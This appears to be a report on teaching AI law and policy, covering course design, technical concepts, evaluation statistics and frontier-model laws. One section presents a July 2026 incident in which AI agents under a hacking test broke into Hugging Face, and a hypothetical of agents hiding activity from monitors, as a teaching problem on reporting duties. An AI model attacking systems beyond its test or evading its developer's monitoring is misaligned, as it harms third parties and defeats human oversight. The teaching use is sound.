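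Whether a teacher can enforce a rule on AI use matters more than how the rule is worded. Levine and Todd can be fairly confident in their grades because both of their exams are closed-book and in person. Stein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Technology, and the Law*, bans AI from both the exam and the weekly reflections in her Florida course. She can enforce the ban in the exam, but not in the reflections, which students write at home and which count for 30% of the grade. For work done at home, Schiff and Shankar require a document with its full revision history. Students who use AI must also add a statement of what they did, what the AI did and how it affected their learning. Reilly sets the rule separately for each assignment, and if the instructions don't mention AI, students can't use it.

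A ban on AI isn't always the best rule, because these students will have AI tools at work and an unenforceable ban mostly penalises honest students. A sensible minimum is for students to do one substantial piece of work in class without AI and disclose any AI use in the rest. A five-minute conversation about a paper also helps, since someone who didn't write it will usually struggle to explain why a given section is there.

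### A 13-week plan for a course on AI bills

A course on drafting and criticising AI bills should give criticism at least as much weight as drafting, because few graduates will work for a legislature and many more will have to identify problems in bills for an agency, a company or a campaign group. It should use mostly state bills, which are numerous and often short. Law schools already teach some of these skills. David Colarusso, for example, has his law students argue the merits of proposed AI legislation and act as legislators and legislative advisers.

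Planning starts from the final assignment, in which each student submits a bill of about five pages, with a note explaining every section, and a critique of a classmate's bill. To write the bill, a student has to show that existing law leaves a problem unsolved, choose an instrument, define what the bill covers, write the duties, decide who enforces them and keep the bill constitutional. The weekly topics follow the order of these steps so that students learn each one before they have to use it.

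| Week | First session | Second session | Work due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parts of a bill, using a very short one | Two problems to choose from: hiring software and companion chatbots | |
| 2 | How these systems work | How people test them | |
| 3 | Existing law: discrimination (*Mobley*) | Existing law: product liability (*Garcia*) | |
| 4 | Instruments a legislature can use | Comparing three instruments on one problem | Two-page problem memo |
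| 5 | Defining the systems covered | Defining the people and companies covered | |
| 6 | Writing duties: Colorado and Texas | Disclosure duties: California's frontier model law | Definitions section |
| 7 | Enforcement: agencies, attorneys general, private lawsuits | In-class exam: criticise an unfamiliar bill | |
| 8 | Free speech limits (*Kohls v. Bonta*) | Conflicts with federal law | |
| 9 | What the bill would cost the state and businesses | Drafting workshop with a legislative drafter | Full first draft |
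| 10 | The EU AI Act: text of selected articles | What an American drafter could borrow | |
| 11 | Committee hearing on half the bills | Committee hearing on the other half | |
| 12 | Students look for ways around each other's bills | Redrafting | Critique of a classmate's bill |
| 13 | Students defend their bills | Students defend their bills | Final bill and notes |

Most of the laws and cases already appear on the George Mason or Houston reading lists. George Mason assigns a one-page Arizona bill on health care, which would suit the first session. The enforcement session could compare Colorado's act, which only the attorney general can enforce, with California's chatbot law, under which injured people can sue. In *Kohls*, a federal court blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content because of the First Amendment, so students can see which wording led to the ruling. The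 instructor should check each law's current status before class, but a law that has since been amended is still useful because students can work out what needed fixing.

Definitions get a whole week because they determine which systems a law covers. A student might begin with "any computational process that assists a hiring decision", which would cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by test score. Narrowing it to systems that make the decision alone would exempt any employer that has a manager click "approve" on the system's recommendations. Students usually need to write a bad definition before they believe the task is hard, and mistakes are easier to fix in week 6 than in the final draft.

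The biggest cut is copyright, which takes up three of George Mason's 13 classes. It is a federal subject, so a state bill can't do much about it, and students can learn it elsewhere. They will, however, miss some of the most developed case law on AI. The plan also drops military AI, facial recognition and legal personhood, because students don't need them for either bill topic. It spends two classes on the EU AI Act, compared with Houston's four, which is enough for students to see how a different legislature drafts but not enough to advise a company on the Act. The technical sessions could easily fill a month, but students only need to learn enough to write a sensible definition and testing duty.

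The plan also has to fit into students' weeks. According to Stein's syllabus, the ABA requires 120 minutes of preparation for each classroom hour. A three-credit course with three classroom hours a week therefore gives students six hours. If drafting takes two of those, four are left for reading. At six minutes a page, which is reasonable for statutes:

- 4 hours × 60 minutes / 6 minutes a page = 40 pages a week, or 20 a session

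That is about as much reading as George Mason assigns for its single weekly class. Colorado's act alone accounts for 25 pages of the reading on that syllabus, so the instructor would have to choose sections. Because the students will write five pages, they are better off reading ten pages of a statute three times than thirty pages once.

The problem memo, the definitions and the first draft could each count for 10% of the grade, the in-class exam for 20%, the critique for 15%, the final bill for 30% and the hearing for 5%. Students could use AI to find similar laws and to look for loopholes in their own drafts if they disclose it. They would take the exam without AI, and in week 13 each student would have to explain any clause the class picked out.

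Law and policy students can both take this course, but policy students will need help with the cases in week 3, and law students with the costs in week 9.

### Signs of a badly built course

A syllabus with a different guest every week often means that no one has planned the course as a whole. Guests repeat each other's introductions and rarely know what students have read. Stein has visiting scholars in five of her 13 classes, but her students write about the readings before each class, and that week's discussion leader has to prepare a question for the visitor. Someone checking a syllabus could cross out every guest and see whether what remains is still a course. Students will probably notice if no assignment depends on what the guests said.

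Another warning sign is a law or regulation that students discuss but never read. Even good courses do this in places. George Mason's class on the EU AI Act assigns a parliamentary summary and briefings from Ernst & Young and the law firm DLA Piper, but not the Act. A summary is fine as an introduction, but it has already resolved the ambiguities that lawyers need to learn to find. Houston does assign the Act, article by article, but its syllabus lists an "Article XXIX(A)" that appears to come from a draft. The instructors should make sure that students read the version that became law.

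Reading loads that nobody can finish are easier to spot, because anyone can calculate the time they require. Aspen Publishing's *AI Law and Policy* (2025) is a casebook of 1,110 pages. Assigning all of it over 13 weeks would mean about 85 pages a week, and students in a two-credit course, with four hours a week to prepare, would have less than three minutes a page. The H2O template includes a warning to instructors that it probably has too much material for one semester, but the warning doesn't help students who are assigned all of it. A list of links can hide how much reading is assigned. One 75-minute Houston class on robots, vehicles and weapons lists about 20 links, most of them to short articles or videos but one to a whole book.

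Reilly's solution is easy to copy. Each Syracuse class has one or two sources that everyone must finish and some background that students only have to scan. Graduate students also choose one or more of the extra readings to study in depth. The instructor then knows what everyone has read and can build the class on it.

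## Teaching how AI systems work to students without a technical background

Law and policy students can learn most of what they need about AI systems without writing any code. They need a handful of concepts, each tied to a policy question, and practice reading AI test results. Some courses go much deeper, but their syllabi don't show whether this makes students better at policy.

### What courses demand

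A course's entry requirements are a poor guide to how technical it is. Persily, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, set no prerequisites for their Stanford course, which Stanford Law School lists again for autumn 2026. The third of its 20 lectures covers seven technical topics in 90 minutes, or about 13 minutes each: neural networks, how developers train them, model architectures, fine-tuning, ways to make a model smaller, the effects of scale, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. For that lecture, students also have 93 pages to read and a video to watch.

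Students without a technical background won't absorb all that in one sitting, which makes the third lecture the weakest part of the course's design. The course can still work because it returns to the technical material when students need it. The fourth lecture covers ways to measure fairness, and later ones cover evaluations, access to model weights, and agents. An instructor who copied only the third lecture would leave out this later teaching.

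Georgetown Law's *Intellectual Property, Entertainment, and Technology Law*, a course catalogue, describes two very different AI courses that require no technical knowledge at the start. One, a seminar on AI and national security, explains training and neural networks in accessible terms, partly through videos. In the other, Artificial Intelligence and the Law, students spend several class hours training neural networks and studying computer code. Suffolk University Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* describes a similar hands-on course in which beginners build their own AI tools.

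Other instructors select students who already have some technical knowledge. Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a spring 2026 course, subtitled The AI Triad, that students could take only with the instructors' permission. The instructors preferred applicants who had taken a technology-related course and ideally had some background in AI. They still planned to open with an intensive technical introduction to bring everyone to a similar level. Selecting students this way probably makes for better discussions, but the students who know least about AI are the least likely to get in. That is fine for an advanced seminar at a school with several AI courses, but it would be a mistake if the school offered only one.

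Some courses teach programming itself. Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle began teaching Computer Programming for Lawyers at Georgetown in 2016. Durusau (2016), in *Computer Programming for Lawyers*, quotes a syllabus that has no prerequisites and says students without computer science training should be able to finish. The work is still demanding. On the course's blog, Ohm describes weekly graded problem sets full of small details and awkward exceptions that take time to get right. The class carries three credits, and Ohm warns other schools that the startup costs are significant.

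Ohm's programming course for law students is a poor model for teaching AI governance, because it is meant to make future lawyers slightly more efficient. *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* (Bestavros, Dogan, Ohm and colleagues, 2022) explains that he teaches them the Python programming language. They spend three weeks learning to extract data from websites, for example. OsgoodePD's *Osgoode's legal information technology course focuses on hands-on learning* (2025) describes a Canadian course with a similar emphasis, in which law students write small Python programs to improve access to justice. A graduate of either course could automate a tedious search but might still not know how a developer trains a chatbot.

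Nguyen's *AI Foundations & Legal Practice*, a course at the University of Florida, uses programming to teach governance. Students must take his short Python class or show that they already know the language. For the first six weeks, they work through a deep learning textbook and learn to build applications with language models. They then use what they know about training to look for the value judgments in an AI system, such as those its developers made when labelling the data. This should suit lawyers who will work with engineers every day, but the course carries only two credits, and six weeks is a lot of class time to take from legal material.

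A policy school could also borrow from Carnegie Mellon University's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum*, a free set of four courses. One includes training in Docker, Kubernetes and Kafka, tools for running software and handling data at scale. Staff who will operate an agency's AI systems may need that training, but staff who write the rules don't. They would get more from the course on responsible AI, which covers audits, impact assessments and the limits of explanations.

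### Six concepts and the policy questions they serve

A concept belongs in the course if misunderstanding it could lead a student to write a bad rule. Six concepts clearly pass that test.

Training begins with a model whose weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, are random. A computer repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. Students need to understand both stages to decide who should be responsible for a harmful model that one company trained and another fine-tuned.

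Models generally improve with scale, meaning more data, more weights and more computing power. Their average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly, but it is much harder to predict when a model will become able to do a particular task, such as finding a flaw in software. The policy question is whether a law can use the scale of training as a stand-in for danger, as compute thresholds do.

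A finished model is essentially a large file of weights. If the developer keeps the weights closed, people can use the model only through servers whose operator can watch for misuse and cut them off. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can study the model or fine-tune away its safeguards, and no one can recall every copy. A student who wants to give a regulator the power to withdraw a dangerous model has to say what withdrawal would mean for a model with published weights.

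A model evaluation tests what a model can or will do. A success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, while a failure may only show that the testers gave the model poor instructions or too little time. If a law allows the release of any model that fails to complete a set of dangerous tasks, developers have little reason to test their models thoroughly. So students have to ask who should run the tests and how hard the testers should try to get the model to succeed.

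An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, by software that carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. The model then chooses its next step and the process repeats, so it can take dozens of actions before a person looks at any of them. Students have to decide which actions should need a person's approval and who is liable for the rest.

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal calculations to try to work out why it produced a given output. They can explain some behaviour this way, but they can't fully account for how a large model reached a decision. A chatbot will readily produce an explanation of its own answer, but that explanation may not describe the real cause. A student who knows this will be more careful about drafting a law that entitles every rejected job applicant to "the model's reasons". Nguyen's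 students consider how the same problem affects legal doctrines that depend on explanations.

These concepts would fill the first technical session of the 13-week course on AI bills. Most students do not need the mathematics of how a computer calculates each adjustment to the weights. The second session, on testing, could include the following two exercises, which need only a calculator or a spreadsheet.

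### Exercise one: a misuse detector

A company scans one million chatbot conversations for misuse, and 100 of them are misuse. Its detector flags 95% of the misuse (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of the innocent conversations (its specificity). The instructor asks what share of the flagged conversations are misuse and has students write down a guess before calculating.

- Misuse flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
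- Innocent conversations flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of the flags are false alarms, even though the detector isn't badly made. Innocent conversations outnumber misuse by almost 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging just 1% of them produces far more flags than there are cases of misuse. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch the five cases the detector misses, but fewer than 1% of flags would be correct even then.

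Students should then apply the result to a rule. If a bill requires the company to suspend every flagged user, almost everyone it suspends will have done nothing wrong. If the bill instead requires a person to check each flag, and each check takes five minutes, the checks will take about 841 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time reviewer. That may be affordable for a large company but not for a small one.

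The company could also make the detector more cautious. The figures in the right-hand column are invented, but they show the kind of choice the company would face.

| | Original setting | More cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 70% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.9% |
| Misuse caught | 95 | 70 |
| Misuse missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 6.5% |

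The original setting catches 25 more cases but raises about 9,000 more false alarms. That is 360 false alarms, or 30 hours of checking, for each extra case. That much checking would be absurd to catch someone writing spam, but it might be worthwhile if the user were trying to make a biological weapon. Nguyen treats this trade-off as a value choice, and students should see that a statistician can calculate how much checking each extra case takes but can't tell them whether it is worth doing.

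The exercise also teaches anyone who will buy or regulate such a tool to question a vendor's accuracy figures. If the vendor tests the same detector on a sample that is half misuse, about 99% of its flags will be right, and the vendor could truthfully advertise that number. A student who has done the calculation will ask how common misuse was in the test sample and how common it is where the agency plans to use the tool.

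### Exercise two: what ten runs can show

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's tests of a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The institute gave the model a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model finished in 6 of 10 runs.

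The task for students is to tell a minister what to conclude. They should start by calculating how uncertain each success rate is. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The Wilson formula works reasonably well for samples this small:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. Students can put the formula in a spreadsheet without knowing how to derive it.

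- Earlier version, 3 of 10: about 11% to 60%
- Later version, 6 of 10: about 31% to 83%

The intervals overlap so much that these runs don't justify telling the minister that the model has become twice as good. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The result is weak evidence that the model improved, but it isn't evidence that the versions are equally good. The institute would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

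In 3 of 10 runs, the later version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. This gives the minister more reason to think the improvement was real, but doesn't show how large it was.

Students also have to notice what the intervals leave out. All ten runs attacked the same simulated network, so the intervals reflect luck from one run to the next, not differences between networks. The model already had access to the network at the start. No one was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. These conditions made the attack easier than many real ones. But the institute also limited how much text the model could process in each run, and it expected better results with a higher limit.

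Even a low success rate may be dangerous if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. On a defended network, though, the first failure might alert someone.

A good briefing might tell the minister that the model can sometimes take over a small, undefended network by itself once someone has let it in. It would add that the later version is probably better, by an unknown amount, and that the tests don't show how either version would do against a well-defended target. This evidence is enough to justify helping small organisations with basic security, which the institute recommends anyway, but not enough to justify announcing that the threat has doubled. The institute warns against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

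When these results go out of date, instructors can replace them with results from any two small samples. The marking scheme should penalise unsupported claims more than arithmetic mistakes, because the minister's office can check the arithmetic.

### Stanford's technical governance lab

In the Stanford technical governance lab that Persily and colleagues describe, students must design a test as well as interpret one. They choose a capability or property of a model, such as deception, persuasion or fairness, and identify a risk that matters for policy. They criticise existing tests for that risk and propose their own, including what to measure, what data to use and how a regulator would use the result. Their report, which is 8 to 15 pages depending on group size, makes up 30% of the grade.

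The basic assignment doesn't require students to run anything, so those who can't program can still get full marks. Students can earn bonus credit by trying their test on a few models. They must all decide whether a test measures what it claims to, a property researchers call construct validity. Law and policy students may have an advantage here, since they have spent years arguing about what words like "fair" and "deceptive" mean.

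Suppose a student worries that chatbots could change how people vote. An existing test might have one AI model rate how persuasive another model's essays are. The student could object that an essay rated persuasive might not change anyone's mind. A better test would survey voters before and after they talk to the chatbot and again a week later, and compare them with voters who read a campaign leaflet. The student would then have to say how large a difference should worry a regulator and what the regulator should do about it. If no result would change what the regulator does, the student needs to redesign the test or choose another risk.

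The lecture on evaluations is sensibly scheduled a month before the lab is due. It covers several problems that students will need to look for, including data contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training.

Oddly, law students don't do the lab. They write a research paper of at least 25 pages instead, partly because the law school has its own grading rules. A law student could therefore hear a lecture on evaluations but finish the course without designing one. An instructor at another law school could avoid this by assigning a three-page version of the lab that covers the risk, the flaw in an existing test and the proposed replacement. Adding computing students to the groups might improve the tests, though mixed teams need extra planning.

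### How deep to go

The best argument for keeping the technical material light is that policymakers rarely build the systems they govern. A health official can find the weak point in a drug trial without having run one, and an AI official can do something similar if an expert is available to answer questions. Each hour of programming also takes time from law, economics or drafting. Harvard University's *Syllabus* describes a computer science course adapted for law students, which starts from high-level concepts and design decisions instead of the low-level details that undergraduates master. The course aims to make students "informed contributors", and that level of knowledge seems about right for most officials.

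Those who want more depth worry that a little knowledge will make students overconfident. After one lecture, a student can use words like "fine-tuning" and "benchmark" correctly without any sense of how often or how strangely AI systems fail. Hands-on work can show students some of those failures. A student who trains a small model, for example, might see it do well on the examples it learned from and badly on new ones. Georgetown Law's course involving neural networks is based on the premise that students must "deeply understand" the technology to follow the legal developments.

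Relying on experts also assumes that experts are available. Ohm argues that lawyers shouldn't simply hire programmers, partly because trained programmers often cost more than new lawyers. He is writing about legal practice, but a small state agency may have the same problem. If the agency has no technical staff to question a vendor's engineer, a policy graduate may have to do it.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because hands-on work doesn't have to involve programming. Fifteen students could each ask a chatbot the same question about eligibility for a public benefit ten times, changing the wording slightly, and mark the 150 answers as right or wrong. They would see how much the answers vary and would probably disagree about how to mark some of them. This exercise is a better use of an hour for future chatbot regulators than writing a program to collect data from a website.

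Bestavros and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, a course on "demystifying technology", perhaps for every law student, that would cover how companies build software, where they keep data and how online services work. They chose the name because a course called "technology" tends to attract students who are already comfortable with the subject, and other schools could easily use a similar name. But the proposal dates from April 2022, before ChatGPT, and a school adopting it now would have to add most of the six concepts above. Bestavros and colleagues also warn that a course giving law and computer science nearly equal time risks watering down both.

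For most students, the six concepts, the two exercises and one hands-on task without code should be enough. Programming makes sense for students who expect to work with engineers or check technical evidence themselves, and should be optional for everyone else.

This recommendation rests on judgment, because none of the syllabi and catalogue entries described here reports a measured learning gain among law or policy students. Bestavros and colleagues list learning outcomes, but they inferred them from syllabi, which can only show what instructors hoped students would learn. The worry about false confidence is plausible but also needs evidence.

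An instructor could test in half an hour whether students' confidence grows faster than their accuracy. On the first day, students would answer ten short questions like those in the exercises and rate how sure they were of each answer, from 0% to 100%. On the last day, they would do the same with similar questions that used different numbers. If a class went from 40% right and 50% sure to 55% right and 85% sure, the students would have learned something, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy would have grown from 10 points to 30, which is what the advocates of depth fear. If one section of the course did hands-on work and another spent the same time in lectures, the instructor could compare their gaps to see whether the hands-on work had helped.

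## Teaching frontier-model rules and compute thresholds

Students can learn frontier-model law by reading the laws, which are fairly short and, in the American states, share much of their wording. Four class sessions should be enough: one on the texts, one on calculating training compute, one on whether compute thresholds make sense, and one on a real incident.

### Reading the four laws

The main laws are the EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American law on frontier AI safety. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts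 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that all three states use the same basic template.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |
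| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Above $500 million a year | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical safety incidents | Similar to California | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit |
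| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main authority | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The state laws use compute to define a frontier model, then add the revenue test to identify large developers. In California, a small company with a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

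Students should read Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act, the definition of a serious incident in Article 3, and Recital 111, which explains how to count compute. Persily and colleagues assign 55 pages of the EU's Code of Practice and a six-page summary of the Act, but not the Act itself. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is a convenient unofficial copy of the California law.

Illinois legislators reused so much of California's text that students can put the two laws side by side and mark every difference. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Students should be able to explain why the trigger matters, since a developer that investigates slowly can put off discovery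 for weeks but may have a reasonable belief on the first day. Both laws allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The exercise also teaches students to be careful with the text. Copying the Illinois definition from the web can remove the superscript and turn 10²⁶ operations into 1026, a threshold that would cover practically every model ever trained.

### Calculating training compute

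A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to change the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

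- 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36% of the American one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not be a frontier model in California. Students can then work out how much more text the model would need to exceed the American threshold. With the same number of parameters, it would need about 27 trillion more tokens, for a total of about 42 trillion.

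Students can check the first result using hardware figures. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its full rated speed. The example model would therefore need about 190,000 chip-weeks, or 16,000 chips for 12 weeks. Real training runs reach much less than full speed, and at 40% the same chips would need about 30 weeks. A cloud company could calculate this from its own records without seeing the model, which is one reason regulators like the measure.

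The formula's result for a mixture-of-experts model depends on which parameters are counted, because the model sends each token through only some of its parts. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only those used for each token gives 9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold. The smaller figure is closer to the number of operations the computers perform. Hooker (2024) complains in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that policies at the time did not explain how to count FLOP for these models.

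### Finding what counts

Once students can do the arithmetic, they should look for weaknesses in the rule. The easiest example is a developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 10% for reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. California and Illinois count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the total is about 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run, so the model would not be covered.

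They have a practical reason. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to total compute, and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a burden. But developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so this part of their argument is now weaker.

A harder question is whether a startup becomes a frontier developer if it downloads a published model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it slightly. The compute definition includes the original training run, which suggests that it does. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the startup itself used very little. The Illinois definition lacks those words, so the startup's defence is weaker there. I expect most students to miss this difference on a first reading.

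Distillation, in which a large model generates text to train a smaller one, needs a second formula. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For example, a model with two trillion parameters might generate one trillion tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters might then train on 12 trillion tokens that include them.

- Generating the text: 2 × (2 × 10¹²) × 10¹² = 4 × 10²⁴
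- Training the small model: 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴
- Total: 1.12 × 10²⁵

Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which puts the small model over the EU threshold. The state definitions don't mention synthetic data generation. Even a distilled model below 10²⁵ FLOP may still be classified as high-impact in Europe, because the Act also lets regulators identify such models with benchmarks and other indicators, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out.

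None of the four laws counts inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A model that works on a problem for an hour can do things it can't do in a minute, even though its training compute is the same. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats this as a serious threat to compute thresholds, though it notes that the gains level off unless engineers find ways to use the extra computing. Adding inference to the total would create another problem, because a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it.

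### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Persily and colleagues assign both papers and SB 53 for the same lecture, which has about 96 pages of reading. An instructor with less time could assign Heim and Koessler's executive summary and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a short primer based on Hooker's essay. Students should know that Hooker ran a research lab at Cohere, which develops AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them.

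Both sides accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler write that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. They still want regulators to use compute as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. Regulators would then use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs.

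Hooker doubts that compute thresholds will catch the right models. Over about two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77%. Much of this improvement came from better data and training methods, whereas similar gains used to come from scale. Hooker also objects that no government had justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Leaderboard scores are weak evidence of danger, but they show that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability each year.

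Heim and Koessler expect that change to be gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold, but they aren't sure which way it should move. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold covers more and more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, so filtering models at 10²⁵ may not save regulators much work.

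Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a set percentile of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. Students should examine this proposal as critically as the thresholds themselves. If coverage depends on what everyone else releases that year, a developer can't be sure before training whether the law will apply. SB 53 takes a slower approach. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, taking into account whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered.

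Heim and Koessler have the better argument about laws like SB 53, where exceeding the compute threshold mostly means having to publish documents and report incidents. Their argument would be much weaker if the law banned every model above the threshold. In a useful assignment, each student chooses a threshold for 2028, states what duty it triggers and names one dangerous model it would miss.

### The Hugging Face problem

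In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident makes a good statutory problem because it was obviously serious, yet it is far from obvious that anyone had to report it. Students need only a short fact sheet, drawn from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models:

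- 11–13 July: the agents, which were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- 20 July: OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them.

The sheet leaves out how the agents got in, which students don't need to know. The instructor should tell them to assume that no one was hurt and that the damage was far below $1 billion.

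The first step is to check which laws applied. California's law did, as did the EU's duties for these models, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and the governor of Illinois had signed SB 315 only days before the attack.

Next, students go through the four parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, so they do not apply here. A third covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain events, including a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI would argue that such a risk materialises only when damage on that scale occurs. A student could reply that the risk was present and caused some harm, but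 OpenAI's reading fits the wording better.

The remaining part, which is harder, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because the agents' evaluation was designed to test hacking, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The fact sheet doesn't show whether the agents deceived anyone, so a good answer will list that as a question for OpenAI's engineers. It will also list the question of how much compute went into the model, since the duty covers only frontier models.

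The drafting history helps OpenAI. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. New York's original bill was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the bill covered events such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this suggested a risk of critical harm. The July attack would probably have met that definition.

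The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Students might argue that stolen personal data would qualify, but they would need evidence that the agents took some. They also have to address Article 2, which exempts testing a model before it goes on the market but not testing in real-world conditions. A court could decide either way on whether a test that was meant to stay isolated counts as real-world testing.

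If students conclude that a duty existed, they should work out who had to report and when. OpenAI, as the developer, would have had to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Counting from 20 July, its deadline would have been 4 August, or 23 July under a 72-hour rule like those coming in New York and Illinois. Hugging Face had no duty under SB 53, though the law also lets members of the public report incidents. Under the EU Act, the report would have gone to the Commission's AI Office, with no fixed number of days for filing it.

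Students often consider only the incident report and overlook that SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OpenAI might have had to discuss the attack in a summary even if it wasn't a critical safety incident. Incident reports and these summaries are both exempt from California's public records law, so the lack of a public report doesn't mean that OpenAI never filed one.

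The best answer is probably that the facts did not clearly trigger California's reporting duty, and that the deception clause is the strongest argument that they did. The instructor can then change one fact, such as having the agents hide their activity from OpenAI's monitors, and give students ten minutes to revise their answers.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to teach a rule that isn't law. Hooker's paper and Heim and Koessler's both discuss President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as current policy, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Stanford lecture uses California's SB 1047 as a case study, which is fine as long as students know that the governor vetoed it. Drafts can also mislead students. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort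 to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York adopted an audit requirement like Illinois's.

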